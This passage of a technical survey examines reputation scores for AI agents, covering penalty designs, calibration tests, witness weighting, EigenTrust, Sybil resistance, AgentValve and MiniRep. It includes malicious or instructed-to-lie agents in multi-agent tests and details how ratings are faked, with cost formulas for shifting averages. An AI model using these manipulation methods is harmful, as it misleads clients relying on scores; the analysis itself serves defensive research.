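| Treatment of the finding | Score just after | Score after 1,000 easy successes |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 1 failure | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| Counts as 20 failures | 0.878 | 0.978 |
| Counts as 100 failures | 0.646 | 0.918 |
| Counts as 20 failures, and all counts shrink by 1% with each later job | 0.878 | 0.990 |
| Counts as 20 failures, and a $1 job has one-sixtieth the weight of a $60 job | 0.878 | 0.887 |
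| Counts as 1 failure, with a cap of 0.80 until the finding expires | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Counts as 1 failure, with a separate flag | 0.961 and a flag | 0.993 and a flag |

**Severity weights** make a violation lower an agent's score more, but the agent can still offset it with enough successes. For this translator, about 28 easy successes cancel a failure of weight 1, so a violation of weight 100 takes 2,786. It is also hard to justify a particular weight, such as counting a leaked contract as 20 late translations rather than 200.

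*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) at least ties severity to consequences. This draft adds safety tests in which an examiner tries to tempt the agent into misbehaving. A critical test, one where failure could cost more than $10,000 or expose passwords or personal data, has a weight of 1.5, while a test for a minor breach of good practice has a weight of 0.3. The safety score is the weighted share of tests that the agent passes, and it requires at least ten tests. An agent that passes nine minor tests and fails one critical test scores 64 out of 100. An earlier version, from March, sets the minimum safety score for the "standard" tier at 60, which this agent would meet. The problem is less serious than with paid jobs because the agent can't choose its own tests, but passing minor tests can still offset a critical failure.

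The draft's worked example also contains an arithmetic error. It divides the weighted passes by the number of tests and reports a safety score of 75. The formula requires dividing by the total weight, which gives 89. The top tier in the March version requires a score of 80, so the agent meets that threshold only when the score is calculated correctly.

**Decay** suits records of ability, which can change with the model, but a finding of deliberate misconduct should not lose weight just because the agent has since done a lot of other work. If the scorer uses decay, enforcement events need a separate, slower schedule, such as one based on the expiry date in the entry.

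*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) subtracts extra penalties inside a moving average to keep past failures from fading. One penalty is proportional to the agent's lifetime failure rate, and another to signs of abnormal behaviour in its most recent tasks. But the lifetime rate is itself an average. If the leak counts as one more failure, the translator's rate falls from 3.5% just after the leak to 0.6% after 1,000 easy successes, so most of that penalty disappears.

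Kumal and colleagues tested their design in five simulated runs of 150 rounds with 19 agents. The full system completed 93.3% of tasks, compared with 89.1% when the system assigned tasks by skill alone. The full system also balances workloads and adjusts rewards, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalties.

**Weighting by task value** works better because it gives less weight to the cheap jobs that cause the dilution. Jøsang and Ismail suggest it for this reason. In the example, a thousand $1 jobs move the score by less than 0.01. But price is only a rough measure of how much a job reveals about an agent. Exposure can be many times the price, as it is for the importer, and a principal that pays itself can set any price.

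**A cap** cannot be diluted, and it works even when the relying party's software reads only the number. But it gives every agent it lowers the same score, it has no effect on an agent already below it (a cap of 0.80 does nothing to an agent scoring 0.75), and the score jumps on the day the finding expires.

**A separate flag** keeps the two kinds of information apart. The number still forecasts whether ordinary jobs will go well, and the flag links to the rule, the evidence and the status of any appeal. A client with a confidential contract can then reject the agent because of the leak, while a client with public product labels can ignore it. But people and programs may never look at the flag, much as eBay's buyers probably looked only at the net score. The flag is the best default when the relying party will read it. Where software sorts agents by a single number, a cap is a sensible backup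 for serious findings, and a higher severity weight is a poor substitute for either.

### One number or several

The thousand product labels are a problem because they count toward the same score as confidential contracts. Combining different kinds of work can mislead even when there is no violation. Stone's first draft awards up to 400 points for browser tasks and up to 600 for completed payments. An agent that completes all 50 of its payments gets the full 600. If it also succeeds at only 25 of 100 browser tasks, it gets another 100, for a total of 700. That is enough for the "standard" tier, which the draft describes as a proven performer. Stone's certificate lists the two parts separately, so a careful relying party could notice the poor browser record, but the tier label hides it.

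*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) argues for separate "reputation cards" for each type of work. In its example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%. Human experts checked the audits. Pooling all the jobs in the beta formula gives the first agent 0.92 and the second 0.86, but the debugging jobs are mostly irrelevant to the audit. The second agent's audit record alone gives about 0.83, while the first agent has no expert-checked audits.

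Each card also reflects how recent the evidence is and how strong the checks were. Chishti and colleagues rank automated code scans below tests, and tests below hostile review by experts. They list as an open problem how to turn this ranking into weights, such as whether one expert review should count for two passed tests or fifty. Their paper describes a concept and includes no experiments.

Separate scores will probably predict better for agents running on language models. Hu and colleagues point out that such an agent's reliability can vary with the prompt, the tools and the task. A human translator who handles contracts well can probably manage a menu, but it is less safe to assume this of a language model.

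The main argument for a single score is that dividing a record also divides the evidence. An agent with 200 successes in 200 jobs has a lower bound of 0.985. If those jobs are spread evenly over twenty categories, each category has ten successes in ten jobs and a lower bound of 0.76, even though the agent is no worse. Categories also need definitions that different services share, and somebody has to decide whether a bilingual sales contract belongs under "legal", "Vietnamese" or "commerce".

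Qi and colleagues' simulation illustrates the shortage of evidence. Each agent has a single reputation score and a score for each of ten skills. Over 50 rounds, 20 agents received about 245 reputation updates in total, and each task involved two to four skills, so each agent had roughly two to five results per skill on average. A measure of how evenly each agent's abilities were spread barely changed, from 2.31 to 2.315, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the agents remained generalists. They also report that specialists emerged, but they identify specialists by each agent's highest-rated skill, which every agent has whether or not it has specialised.

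A compromise is to let the overall record fill in where the specific record is thin:

specific score = (successes in this type of work + *k* × overall score) / (jobs of this type + *k*)

Here *k* is the number of jobs of the specific type that the overall record counts as. Suppose the translator has an overall score of 0.965 but only three successes in five contract jobs, and *k* is 10. Its contract score is (3 + 9.65)/15, or 0.84. If it later has 30 successes in 50 contract jobs, the score is 0.66, because the contract record now outweighs the overall one. The right value of *k* depends on how well results in one type of work predict results in another, which a scorer can measure from past records. *k* might be high for paying refunds and low for legal accuracy.

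For routine, low-value jobs, a single figure is probably enough, and a small buyer may not use anything more complicated. When failure is expensive or the task is unusual, the specific record deserves more attention, even if it is short.

### Testing a score against later outcomes

The basic empirical test of a score is calibration. Of the jobs scored as having a 90% chance of success, about 90% should succeed.

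The test has to use outcomes that played no part in the score. A scorer could calculate every agent's score from records up to the end of June, then compare those scores with results in July, the held-out period. The eBay figures from 1999 were a rough version of this test, since they related sellers' existing records to how their next sales turned out.

Suppose July has 200 jobs:

| Score at the end of June | Jobs in July | Successes | Success rate |
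|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |

The scores rank the groups correctly but are too high for both the top and bottom groups. The bottom group's shortfall could easily be luck, but the top group's is unlikely to be, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.95 would have 90 or fewer successes in 100 jobs only about 3% of the time.

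The Brier score reduces the comparison to one number: the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. After a forecast of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the job succeeds and 0.9025 if it fails. The average over all 200 jobs is 0.146.

That number means little without a baseline. In July, 158 of the 200 jobs succeeded, or 79%. Forecasting 0.79 for every job would have given a Brier score of 0.166, so the reputation scores reduced the error by about 12%. In a market where 97% of jobs succeed, forecasting 0.97 for every agent gives a score of 0.029, which looks impressive even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between agents.

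In Qi and colleagues' simulation, 86.8% of tasks succeeded, but the agents' final reputation scores averaged 0.488. Forecasting a 48.8% chance of success for every task would give a Brier score of about 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Qi and colleagues use the score to help choose between agents, and a badly calibrated score can still rank agents correctly. But a relying party that took 0.488 to mean a 49% chance of success would turn away good agents.

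The figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. All agents started at 0.5, and the task results that feed the score averaged 0.82, so a moving average should have risen whatever the value of λ. In a log from rounds 31 and 32, agents had scores between 0.72 and 0.84, yet the highest final score was 0.558.

A held-out test has limits even when the data are sound. Clients mostly hire agents with high scores, so the test will include few outcomes for agents with low ones. Serious violations may also be too rare to affect the result. If one job in 1,000 involves a leak, a score could predict ordinary success very well and still be useless for predicting leaks. Evaluators should therefore break down results by type and value of job. The score of the translator with 1,000 product labels might be well calibrated for labels but far too high for contracts.

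None of the descriptions of agent scores cited so far reports such a test for a score in live use, although one may exist elsewhere. Stone's second draft comes closest, since it plans one. After 90 days, the test would measure how closely agents' safety scores match their real-world safety incidents, using r², a statistic that runs from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. An r² below 0.3 would trigger a full review of the safety tests.

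This would be a useful check, but it covers only the safety score, which contributes 100 of the 1,000 points. It also measures correlation, not calibration, so a score could pass while being far too optimistic about every agent. The draft requires this assumption to be validated before public launch, but the rollout plan in the March version makes the score generally available in month 8 and doesn't assess its predictive value until month 12.

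## Weighing what other agents report

An agent that used only its own experience could judge almost no other agents, because it would have dealt with so few. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, traced payments on Ethereum between owners of ERC-8004 agents from late January to early August 2026. They found 1,055 owners who had dealt with another owner, and 1,628 links in which one had paid another, which is fewer than two in a thousand of the about 1.1 million possible links. Of the 12,527 payments, 87% went to someone the payer had paid before.

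An agent has to depend on reports about everyone else. A client may misjudge the work, or may lie to help a friend or hurt a rival. One party may also control several clients. Xiong and colleagues suspect that most reviewers in ERC-8004's registries belong to coordinated groups.

### Discounting a witness

The simplest remedy is to scale down a witness's evidence before adding it to one's own. Suppose the purchasing agent has hired a translator three times, with two successes and one failure. The beta formula gives a score of 3/5, or 0.60. A witness then reports 40 successes and no failures. At full weight, the report raises the score to 43/45, or 0.96. If the purchasing agent gives the witness a weight of 0.1, the 40 successes count as four and the score is 7/9, or 0.78.

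The purchasing agent should weight a witness's reports by how accurate its earlier reports were, which the agent can judge from what happened when it acted on them. It should not use the witness's record as a worker, because an excellent translator may still lie about its competitors. A witness whose verdicts are only as accurate as a coin toss should get a weight near zero, not one half.

Discounting limits each account's influence on the score, but not the number of accounts. If ten accounts, each with a weight of 0.1, report 40 successes apiece, the score goes back up to 0.96. A median or a trimmed mean would remove a few extreme reports, but it fails once most reports are fake.

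### Merging direct and indirect evidence

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its method from ad-hoc networks, in which devices relay one another's messages without central control. In its system, RAPS, each agent keeps three ratings of every peer it deals with: one for the work it has seen the peer do, one for the peer's credibility as a witness, and an overall reputation that combines direct and indirect evidence. Each rating is a beta distribution whose counts shrink by 10% with each new observation. The counts track misbehaviour, so a lower score is better, and agents send work only to peers whose reputation score is below 0.7.

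When a peer delivers a message, the agent updates its ratings as follows:

1. A "watchdog", which is a call to a language model, judges whether the message is useful and consistent with the task. The verdict changes both the direct rating and the overall reputation.
2. The agent can ask a few witnesses for their own direct ratings of the peer. Witnesses do not pass on what they have heard from others.
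3. The agent tests each report by taking the difference between the witness's average and its own, and dividing by √(variance of the witness's rating + variance of its own). If the result reaches a tolerance δ, the witness loses credibility.
4. The agent multiplies the counts of each accepted witness by a discount ω, between 0 and 1, and adds them to the overall reputation.

The test works well when the agent already knows the peer. If the agent has seen two bad messages in 20 and a witness reports 18 bad in 20, the result is about 7, far beyond any sensible tolerance. The agent most needs to be careful when it has no experience of the peer, but its own average is then 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so no report can score above 1.73. With a tolerance of 2, the agent would accept every report about a stranger.

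The test can also penalise honest witnesses. If a translator works hard for large clients and neglects small ones, a large client's truthful praise will look false to a small client. RAPS makes an exception for witnesses the agent already trusts, but the published rule appears to be reversed. It admits witnesses whose credibility rating is above a threshold, yet that rating rises each time a witness fails the test.

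Li and colleagues intend the discount to keep reports from overwhelming direct experience, but whether it does depends on how often the agent asks. A witness reports its full counts every time, so asking again adds the same evidence again. Suppose ω is 0.1 and the agent consults one equally experienced witness after every message. The agent's own evidence and the witness's contribution each eventually level off at about ten observations. With three such witnesses, reports outweigh direct experience by three to one. The agent would avoid this by adding only what a witness has observed since its last report.

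In the main robustness test, five agents answered general-knowledge questions, and the researchers instructed some of them to lie. With three liars among the five, RAPS answered 83.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.3% when the researchers removed the reputation layer. With no liars, the figures were 88.2% and 86.9%. The effect is large even for only 153 questions, but it provides little evidence about witnesses, because the liars gave misleading answers and the test did not target false reports about peers. The researchers also removed the whole reputation layer, and their published pseudocode includes the watchdog's verdicts but no step for consulting witnesses, so the watchdog may account for most or all of the gain.

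### EigenTrust

In RAPS, each agent decides for itself which witnesses to believe. EigenTrust, which Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, also uses the whole network's opinion of the witnesses. An agent's reports count for more if trusted agents trust it, and the same rule applies to those agents.

Each agent first computes its local trust in every partner, which is the number of satisfactory dealings minus the number of unsatisfactory ones, or zero if the result is negative. It then divides these values by their total so that they add up to 1. This prevents an agent from gaining influence by giving a friend a million points. The matrix *C* holds the results, with *c*ᵢⱼ as the share of agent *i*'s trust that goes to agent *j*. The scores *t* satisfy

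*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*

where *p* divides a fixed amount of starting trust among chosen "pre-trusted" agents, and *a* sets how much they matter. For a single agent *j*, this means

*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × (sum over all *i* of *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ) + *ap*ⱼ

The formula can be pictured as a long random walk that starts at a pre-trusted agent. At each step, the walker follows one of the current agent's trust links with probability 1 − *a*, or jumps back to a pre-trusted agent with probability *a*. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends at that agent. To compute the scores, a program starts with *t* = *p* and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

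Suppose *a* is 0.2 and only agent A is pre-trusted. A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to X, and B gives all of its trust to A. X and Y, which one principal controls, give all of theirs to each other. The equations are:

- *t*(A) = 0.8 × *t*(B) + 0.2
- *t*(B) = 0.8 × 0.9 × *t*(A)
- *t*(X) = 0.8 × [0.1 × *t*(A) + *t*(Y)]
- *t*(Y) = 0.8 × *t*(X)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *t*(A) = 0.2/0.424, or 0.472, and the other scores follow. The table compares this result with three variations.

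| Case | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is pre-trusted; X and Y trust each other | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Only A is pre-trusted; X returns its trust to A | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.044 | 0 |
| All four are equally pre-trusted; X and Y trust each other | 0.212 | 0.203 | 0.297 | 0.288 |
| Only X is pre-trusted; X and Y trust each other | 0 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 |

Colluding with Y raises X's score from 0.044 to 0.105, even though X's work is no better. The score rises because a walker that reaches X can leave the pair only by jumping back to A. On average, it visits X 2.8 times before that happens, compared with once if X sends it straight back to A. X's score grows by a smaller factor, about 2.4, because A now gets fewer visits and so sends fewer walkers to X.

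The gain is limited because the combined score of a closed ring like this one is the trust that enters it from outside divided by *a*. Here, that is 0.038/0.2, or 0.189, and the principal cannot increase it by adding more identities to the ring. If A had given X no trust, X and Y would both score zero. A larger *a* also reduces the advantage. When *a* is 0.5, collusion raises X's score by only about 30%, but the scores then depend more on who is pre-trusted and less on what the other agents report.

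The choice of pre-trusted agents can determine the whole ranking. If only X is pre-trusted, A and B score zero, although no agent's behaviour has changed. If all four share the starting trust equally, X ranks first. Whoever chooses the pre-trusted agents therefore has some of an operator's power, and a pre-trusted agent that misplaces its trust misleads everyone who uses the scores.

EigenTrust also discards information that a relying party might want. If an agent has had good dealings with only one partner, it gives that partner all of its trust, whether they had one good dealing or 500. A known cheat and a stranger both get zero local trust. Since the scores across the network add up to 1, A's 0.472 is its share of the total trust, not a forecast that 47% of its jobs will succeed.

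### Why a score that treats everyone alike cannot stop Sybils

A reputation score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust links and their strengths, so that renaming the agents changes nothing. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that a symmetric score cannot resist Sybil identities unless it ranks everyone equally. This result applies to symmetric scores that give every agent an equal share of the starting trust, which might seem like the fair choice for an open network.

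The proof assumes that a principal can create any number of identities for free, with any links among them, but cannot make anyone else trust it more. Suppose X wants to rank as high as A, the top agent. X's principal copies the entire network, creating a false A, a false B and so on, with the same links among them. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric formula must give the real A and the false A the same score. X's principal then controls an identity that ties for first place.

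The attack in the theorem could be expensive. To copy a network of 170,000 agents, a principal would need 170,000 registrations, and even a small fee for each would add up. The theorem does not show that every asymmetric score is safe. EigenTrust with only A pre-trusted is asymmetric, and X still more than doubled its score by using Y.

Measuring trust from the relying party's own position solves the problem if trust works like a flow with limited capacity. Suppose A is willing to risk up to $90 on B and $10 on X, while X and Y vouch for each other up to $1,000. A's trust in Y is the largest amount that can flow from A to Y through these links. Every route to Y passes through A's $10 link to X, so A's trust in Y is $10. In general, a set of links whose removal would separate two agents is called a "cut", and the largest flow between the agents equals the total capacity of the smallest cut.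 A false copy of the network does not help X either, because A has no links to it.

Each relying party gets its own score for an agent, so there is no single public score. If no chain of trust connects the two, the score is zero, however good the agent's work is. An agent can still improve its rank without raising its own score by withdrawing support from a rival whose score depends on that support.

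Even a Sybil-resistant trust limit does not by itself cap a relying party's total losses. X could create 100 identities behind A's $10 link, and each would appear trustworthy for up to $10. If A checked them separately and paid them all, it could lose $1,000.

### AgentValve: turning trust limits into payment limits

AgentValve prevents this by setting trust capacity aside whenever an agent makes a payment. It runs as a blockchain contract and adapts Bazaar, an earlier system for limiting fraud in marketplaces with a central operator. Ostra had used similar limits against unwanted messages, and SumUp had used them against fake votes.

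Suppose the importer trusts B for $100 and B trusts a translator for $80. To pay the translator $60, the purchasing agent submits a route through B. The contract checks that both links have at least $60 of free capacity, reserves $60 on each, and sends the money to the translator. Until the purchasing agent rates the work, other payments can use only the remaining $40 on the first link and $20 on the second. A payment can also be split across several routes.

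If the rating is positive, the contract frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct $60 link from the importer to the translator. A neutral rating only frees the capacity. A negative rating permanently removes $60 from both links, so the importer trusts B less and B trusts the translator less. If no rating arrives before a deadline, anyone can have the contract apply a neutral one.

Every payment from an honest agent to a dishonest one must cross a link from the honest group to the dishonest group. At any moment, therefore, honest agents can lose no more than the total capacity of those links, counting both unresolved payments and any further payments the contract would allow. This limit does not depend on the number of Sybil identities behind the links.

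Reserving capacity lets malicious buyers destroy capacity between honest agents by paying through them and then leaving negative ratings. A buyer first needs a link into the honest group, which it can get only by paying honest sellers and rating them positively. The contract also limits the length of each route. If routes can have at most six links, a buyer who pays honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $500 of capacity between honest agents. Somebody who wants to disrupt a competitor may still be willing to pay that.

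Newcomers have no incoming trust, so AgentValve relies on "TrustRoots", a set of agents assumed to be honest. A new seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A translator would have to pay $60 to take its first $60 job this way. It can reuse the capacity after each successful job, but it may need several jobs to recover the fee. A new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot without a fee. TrustRoots have much the same role as pre-trusted agents in EigenTrust, but a mistake by one of them costs at most the capacity it has granted.

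Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve by adding up to 10,000 Sybil identities to their Ethereum payment network. The amount at risk stayed at the limit under AgentValve, but grew in proportion to the number of Sybils under two simple scores, one based on the number of positive ratings and the other on payment volume. This confirms that the program follows the rule, but the comparison shows little else, because the researchers set both simple scores to allow a fixed amount per identity.

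How often the system lets honest agents trade is more informative, because it does not follow from the design. The researchers tried 100 payments of at most about $12 between owners whom some chain of payments connected. With up to four routes of at most six links each, the system allowed 41. Raising the limits to eight routes and ten links allowed 50, and 44 would have failed under any limits. Only 1.8% of all ordered pairs of owners were connected this way, so if the sample was typical, fewer than one in a hundred payments between randomly chosen owners would go through.

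Even this may be optimistic, since the researchers treated every past payment as if the buyer had been satisfied. The network is also fragile. Removing its most important link disconnected 12% of the connected pairs, and removing 50 links disconnected half. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the system allowed every sampled payment under the looser route limits. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature market but block most payments in a new one.

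The transaction fee is about $0.04 to $0.21 when the buyer and seller already have a direct link, and higher for complicated routes. At the same prices, eight separate routes of eight links each would cost roughly $0.70 to $3.40.

AgentValve's guarantee covers potential losses at one moment, not total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice bad work before the deadline, the outcome defaults to neutral, which frees the same capacity for another loss. A mistaken positive rating is worse because it raises the seller's limit. If the importer approves a fluent but inaccurate translation of a contract, the translator's limit goes up by $60. A dishonest buyer can also pay an honest seller, leave a positive rating and then obtain a refund, and the new capacity remains after the refund. A buyer can also tie up capacity by repeatedly making payments and not rating them, a problem the researchers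 leave for future work.

The limit also covers only the payment itself, which is a small part of the importer's exposure.

### When raters share a model

Sybil defences are meant to detect identities that share a principal. But honest agents with different principals can still make the same errors if they run on the same language model, a concern Ruan and Zhang raise about repeated tasks. For example, clients' agents built on one model may all mistake a fluent translation for an accurate one.

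Correlated errors among raters can greatly reduce the value of a long record. If the errors of each pair of raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* ratings is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 900 ratings is about as precise as the average of ten independent ones.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than AgentValve, addresses shared models directly. The system is for multi-agent debate and does not score sellers in a marketplace. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after seeing the others', and then combine them into one.

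MiniRep puts agents that run on the same model into a "clone group" and limits the group's combined weight. If the group has *m* members and its heaviest member has weight *w*, the limit is

*w* × [1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1)]

The table shows the limit when all members have a weight of 1, next to the number of independent raters the group would be equivalent to if its members' errors had a correlation of 0.8.

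| Agents sharing a model | Limit on combined weight in MiniRep | Equivalent independent raters at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 1.25 |

MiniRep's limit and the statistical value are close for small groups, but as groups grow, the limit keeps rising while the statistical value levels off. The 0.15 is a fixed setting, not an estimate of how strongly the agents' errors correlate.

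MiniRep also chooses seven of the ten agents to decide each answer. It tries to include at least three models and no more than three agents from any one model. When measuring agreement among the answers, it counts all agents on the same model as one source. Before combining the answers, it checks each one with a small language model trained to recognise mistakes and another program trained to recognise attacks. An agent with an excellent record can therefore still lose its influence when its answer looks suspicious.

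The tests used groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks in each of three areas, with seven kinds of attack. On competition mathematics, MiniRep averaged 61.95% under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven alternatives. It beat all the alternatives in 84 of 112 attack conditions, including all 28 in which seven agents ran on stronger models and three on weaker ones. On programming tasks, it led by only 0.23 percentage points. On labelling emotions, it came first on one measure but trailed the beta score on the other.

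These results do not show how much the clone-group limit helps. MiniRep was 7.5 points ahead in mathematics without any attack, and it lost more accuracy under attack than the beta score did, 4.8 points against 0.9. MiniRep checks answers before combining them, which may explain much of its lead, since the alternatives received the quality estimates only after combining them. The comparison with EigenTrust is also weaker than it sounds. The agents did not rate one another, so Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same local trust values, and giving some agents' reports more weight than others' could not change the EigenTrust scores.

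The same limit would be hard to apply in a marketplace. MiniRep assumes that the system knows which model each agent uses, but in an open registry a principal could lie about its agents' models to gain influence. The limit would also penalize honest clients who chose a popular model, since 900 of them would together count for about five. It would be better to measure how often raters on the same model make the same mistakes. This is fairly easy in a debate, where every agent answers the same question. Clients in a marketplace usually rate different jobs, so somebody would first have to pay for several of them to judge the same translation.

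## How scores are manipulated, and what it costs

A principal who wants a better score for an agent, or a worse one for a rival, can post false ratings, create more accounts to post them from, or keep every rating true but change what the record describes. These methods are old, and ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a position paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, already described threats to reputation systems and recommended responses. On a public blockchain, the fees are visible, so anyone can calculate what an attack costs.

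### Five attacks and the traces they leave

**False praise** adds good ratings that the work did not earn. The translator's principal opens a few wallets and rates the translator 100 from each. The usual signs are comments that would fit any agent and reviewers who rate only once. On 7 February 2026, for example, agent 1380 on Base received two ratings of 100 about an hour apart. On Quicknode's explorer, the first comment praises "verifiable reputations" and the second credits the reputation system with "more secure autonomous decision-making". Neither mentions a job, so a buyer learns nothing from them about the agent's work. This doesn't prove fraud, because an enthusiastic user could have written both.

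**False blame** means adding undeserved bad ratings. For example, a competitor gives the translator a zero and claims it missed a deadline. This leaves a very low rating from an account with no other sign of having hired the agent, but a real client who was cheated on a first order would leave much the same trace. *ERC-8259*, a draft Ethereum proposal for a registry of agents and threats, lists false threat reports among its main weak points. One remedy under discussion is to require several signers for critical updates.

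**A ring of mutual raters** makes its members' ratings seem to matter more. For example, five agents with the same principal hire and praise one another, so each gains good ratings and a history as a reviewer. This leaves a group with many links between its members and few from outside, like X and Y in the EigenTrust example. Two honest companies that trade with each other every week would produce a weaker version of the same pattern.

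**Taking only easy tasks** raises a score by changing the mix of jobs. The translator accepts product labels, declines contracts and accurately reports a 99% success rate. An investigator might notice a narrow range of prices or task types, but the refusals usually leave no record. The principal may also have an innocent reason for them, such as knowing that the agent is bad at contracts.

**Buying an identity with a good record** gives the buyer ratings that someone else earned. Whoever buys the translator's token, for example, gets its 900 genuine ratings. The transfer is public, and the buyer may then change the payment address or the kind of work the agent does. But many transfers are harmless. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had received 6,975 newly registered tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. If the seller hands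 over the private key instead, no transfer is recorded.

The first three attacks need accounts that look independent, so their cost depends mainly on the price of another account.

### Why an open network cannot exclude fake identities for free

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers large peer-to-peer systems that protect themselves against faulty computers by giving the same task to several of them. The protection fails if one owner secretly runs all the computers that receive the task.

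His argument starts from the fact that participants in such a network know one another only through messages. One principal with two identities can send exactly the same messages as two principals. If no authority vouches for the identities, the network can only set a test that one principal could not pass twice at the same time, such as a computing puzzle that keeps an ordinary machine busy for a minute.

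A principal with a hundred machines can still pass the test as a hundred participants, and unless the network tests everyone at the same moment, a single machine can solve the puzzle for one identity after another. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers doesn't help, because a principal who gets enough identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under the unrealistic assumptions that everyone has similar resources and that participants can coordinate closely.

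An authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if it can tell which identities belong to the same participant. About half of the papers covered by *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* either recommend certification or state the problem without offering a solution. The survey also notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate.

The alternative is to let fake identities in and make each one expensive. If an attack needs 20 identities and would bring in $60, a fee of more than $3 per identity makes it unprofitable. An honest client pays the fee only once, but even that may be too much. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median payment over x402 is one cent. Few clients would pay $3 to rate a one-cent purchase.

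### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

Posting a rating under ERC-8004 costs only the network's transaction fee, so ERC-8004 is useful for studying what happens when identities are cheap. In the third version of their study, from October 2026, Xiong and colleagues analysed every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch until 13 May 2026, along with the linked files and x402 payments.

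| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Records with neither a payment proof nor a task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
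| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy score:

1. *Commensurability*: the ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. *Robustness*: a minority of hostile raters cannot move the score at will.
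3. *Groundedness*: each rating reflects a real dealing that others can verify.
4. *Economic soundness*: manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They conclude that the registry, as people use it today, meets none of them.

An average over all of an agent's records can mix stars, percentages and dollars. On Ethereum, 19 ratings carry the tag "review". Their median is 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, so some reviewers probably used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. On Base, 764 values are above 100, and 730 of those are revenue figures.

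The evidence on groundedness is nearly as clear. Besides looking for payment proofs and task links, Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone by the method x402 uses for USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Only 6.2% had, and these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Xiong and colleagues call the result conservative because reviewers pass if they have paid any agent, even one they hadn't rated. But clients who pay from one wallet and rate from another would fail the test, as would clients of free services.

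*SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for decentralised agent economies, found a similar result in a smaller check. Of the 219 feedback files it could parse, two cite successful payments, both for the same agent, and none identifies a task.

### The price of moving an average

The registry's own summary function returns a plain average, and the contract accepts ratings from −10^38 to 10^38. One rating can therefore move any agent's average to any level. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, one more rating of (*n* + 1)*T* − *nm* brings the average to *T*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

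Limiting values to between 0 and 100 blocks this, and a modified version of the registry called Nuwa already does so. The attacker then has to post many ratings at the ceiling *V*. After *k* of them, the mean is (*nm* + *kV*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *T* and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *n*(*T* − *m*)/(*V* − *T*)

An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 more ratings of 100, the maximum, to raise its average to 90. At $0.0027 each on Base, these cost about five cents in total, compared with $1.10 on Ethereum. Reaching 95 takes 60 added ratings and costs about 16 cents on Base. An agent with 200 ratings that average 80 would need 200 more to reach 90, at a cost of only 54 cents.

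Most agents have far fewer ratings than this. The average per rated agent is 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. The median agent needs only one rating of 100 to reach a threshold of 90, so the median cost in the table equals the fee for a single rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the network, need five or fewer. These figures cover only tags that seem to use a 0–100 scale.

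False blame costs even less when the victim has a high score. If the lowest allowed rating is zero, an attacker needs *n*(*m* − *T*)/*T* zeros to pull the mean of *n* ratings from *m* down to *T*. An agent with 20 ratings at 90 falls below 80 after three zeros, which cost less than a cent. Raising a mean from 80 to 90 took 20 ratings of 100, because each was only 10 points above the target, while a zero is 80 points below the target of 80.

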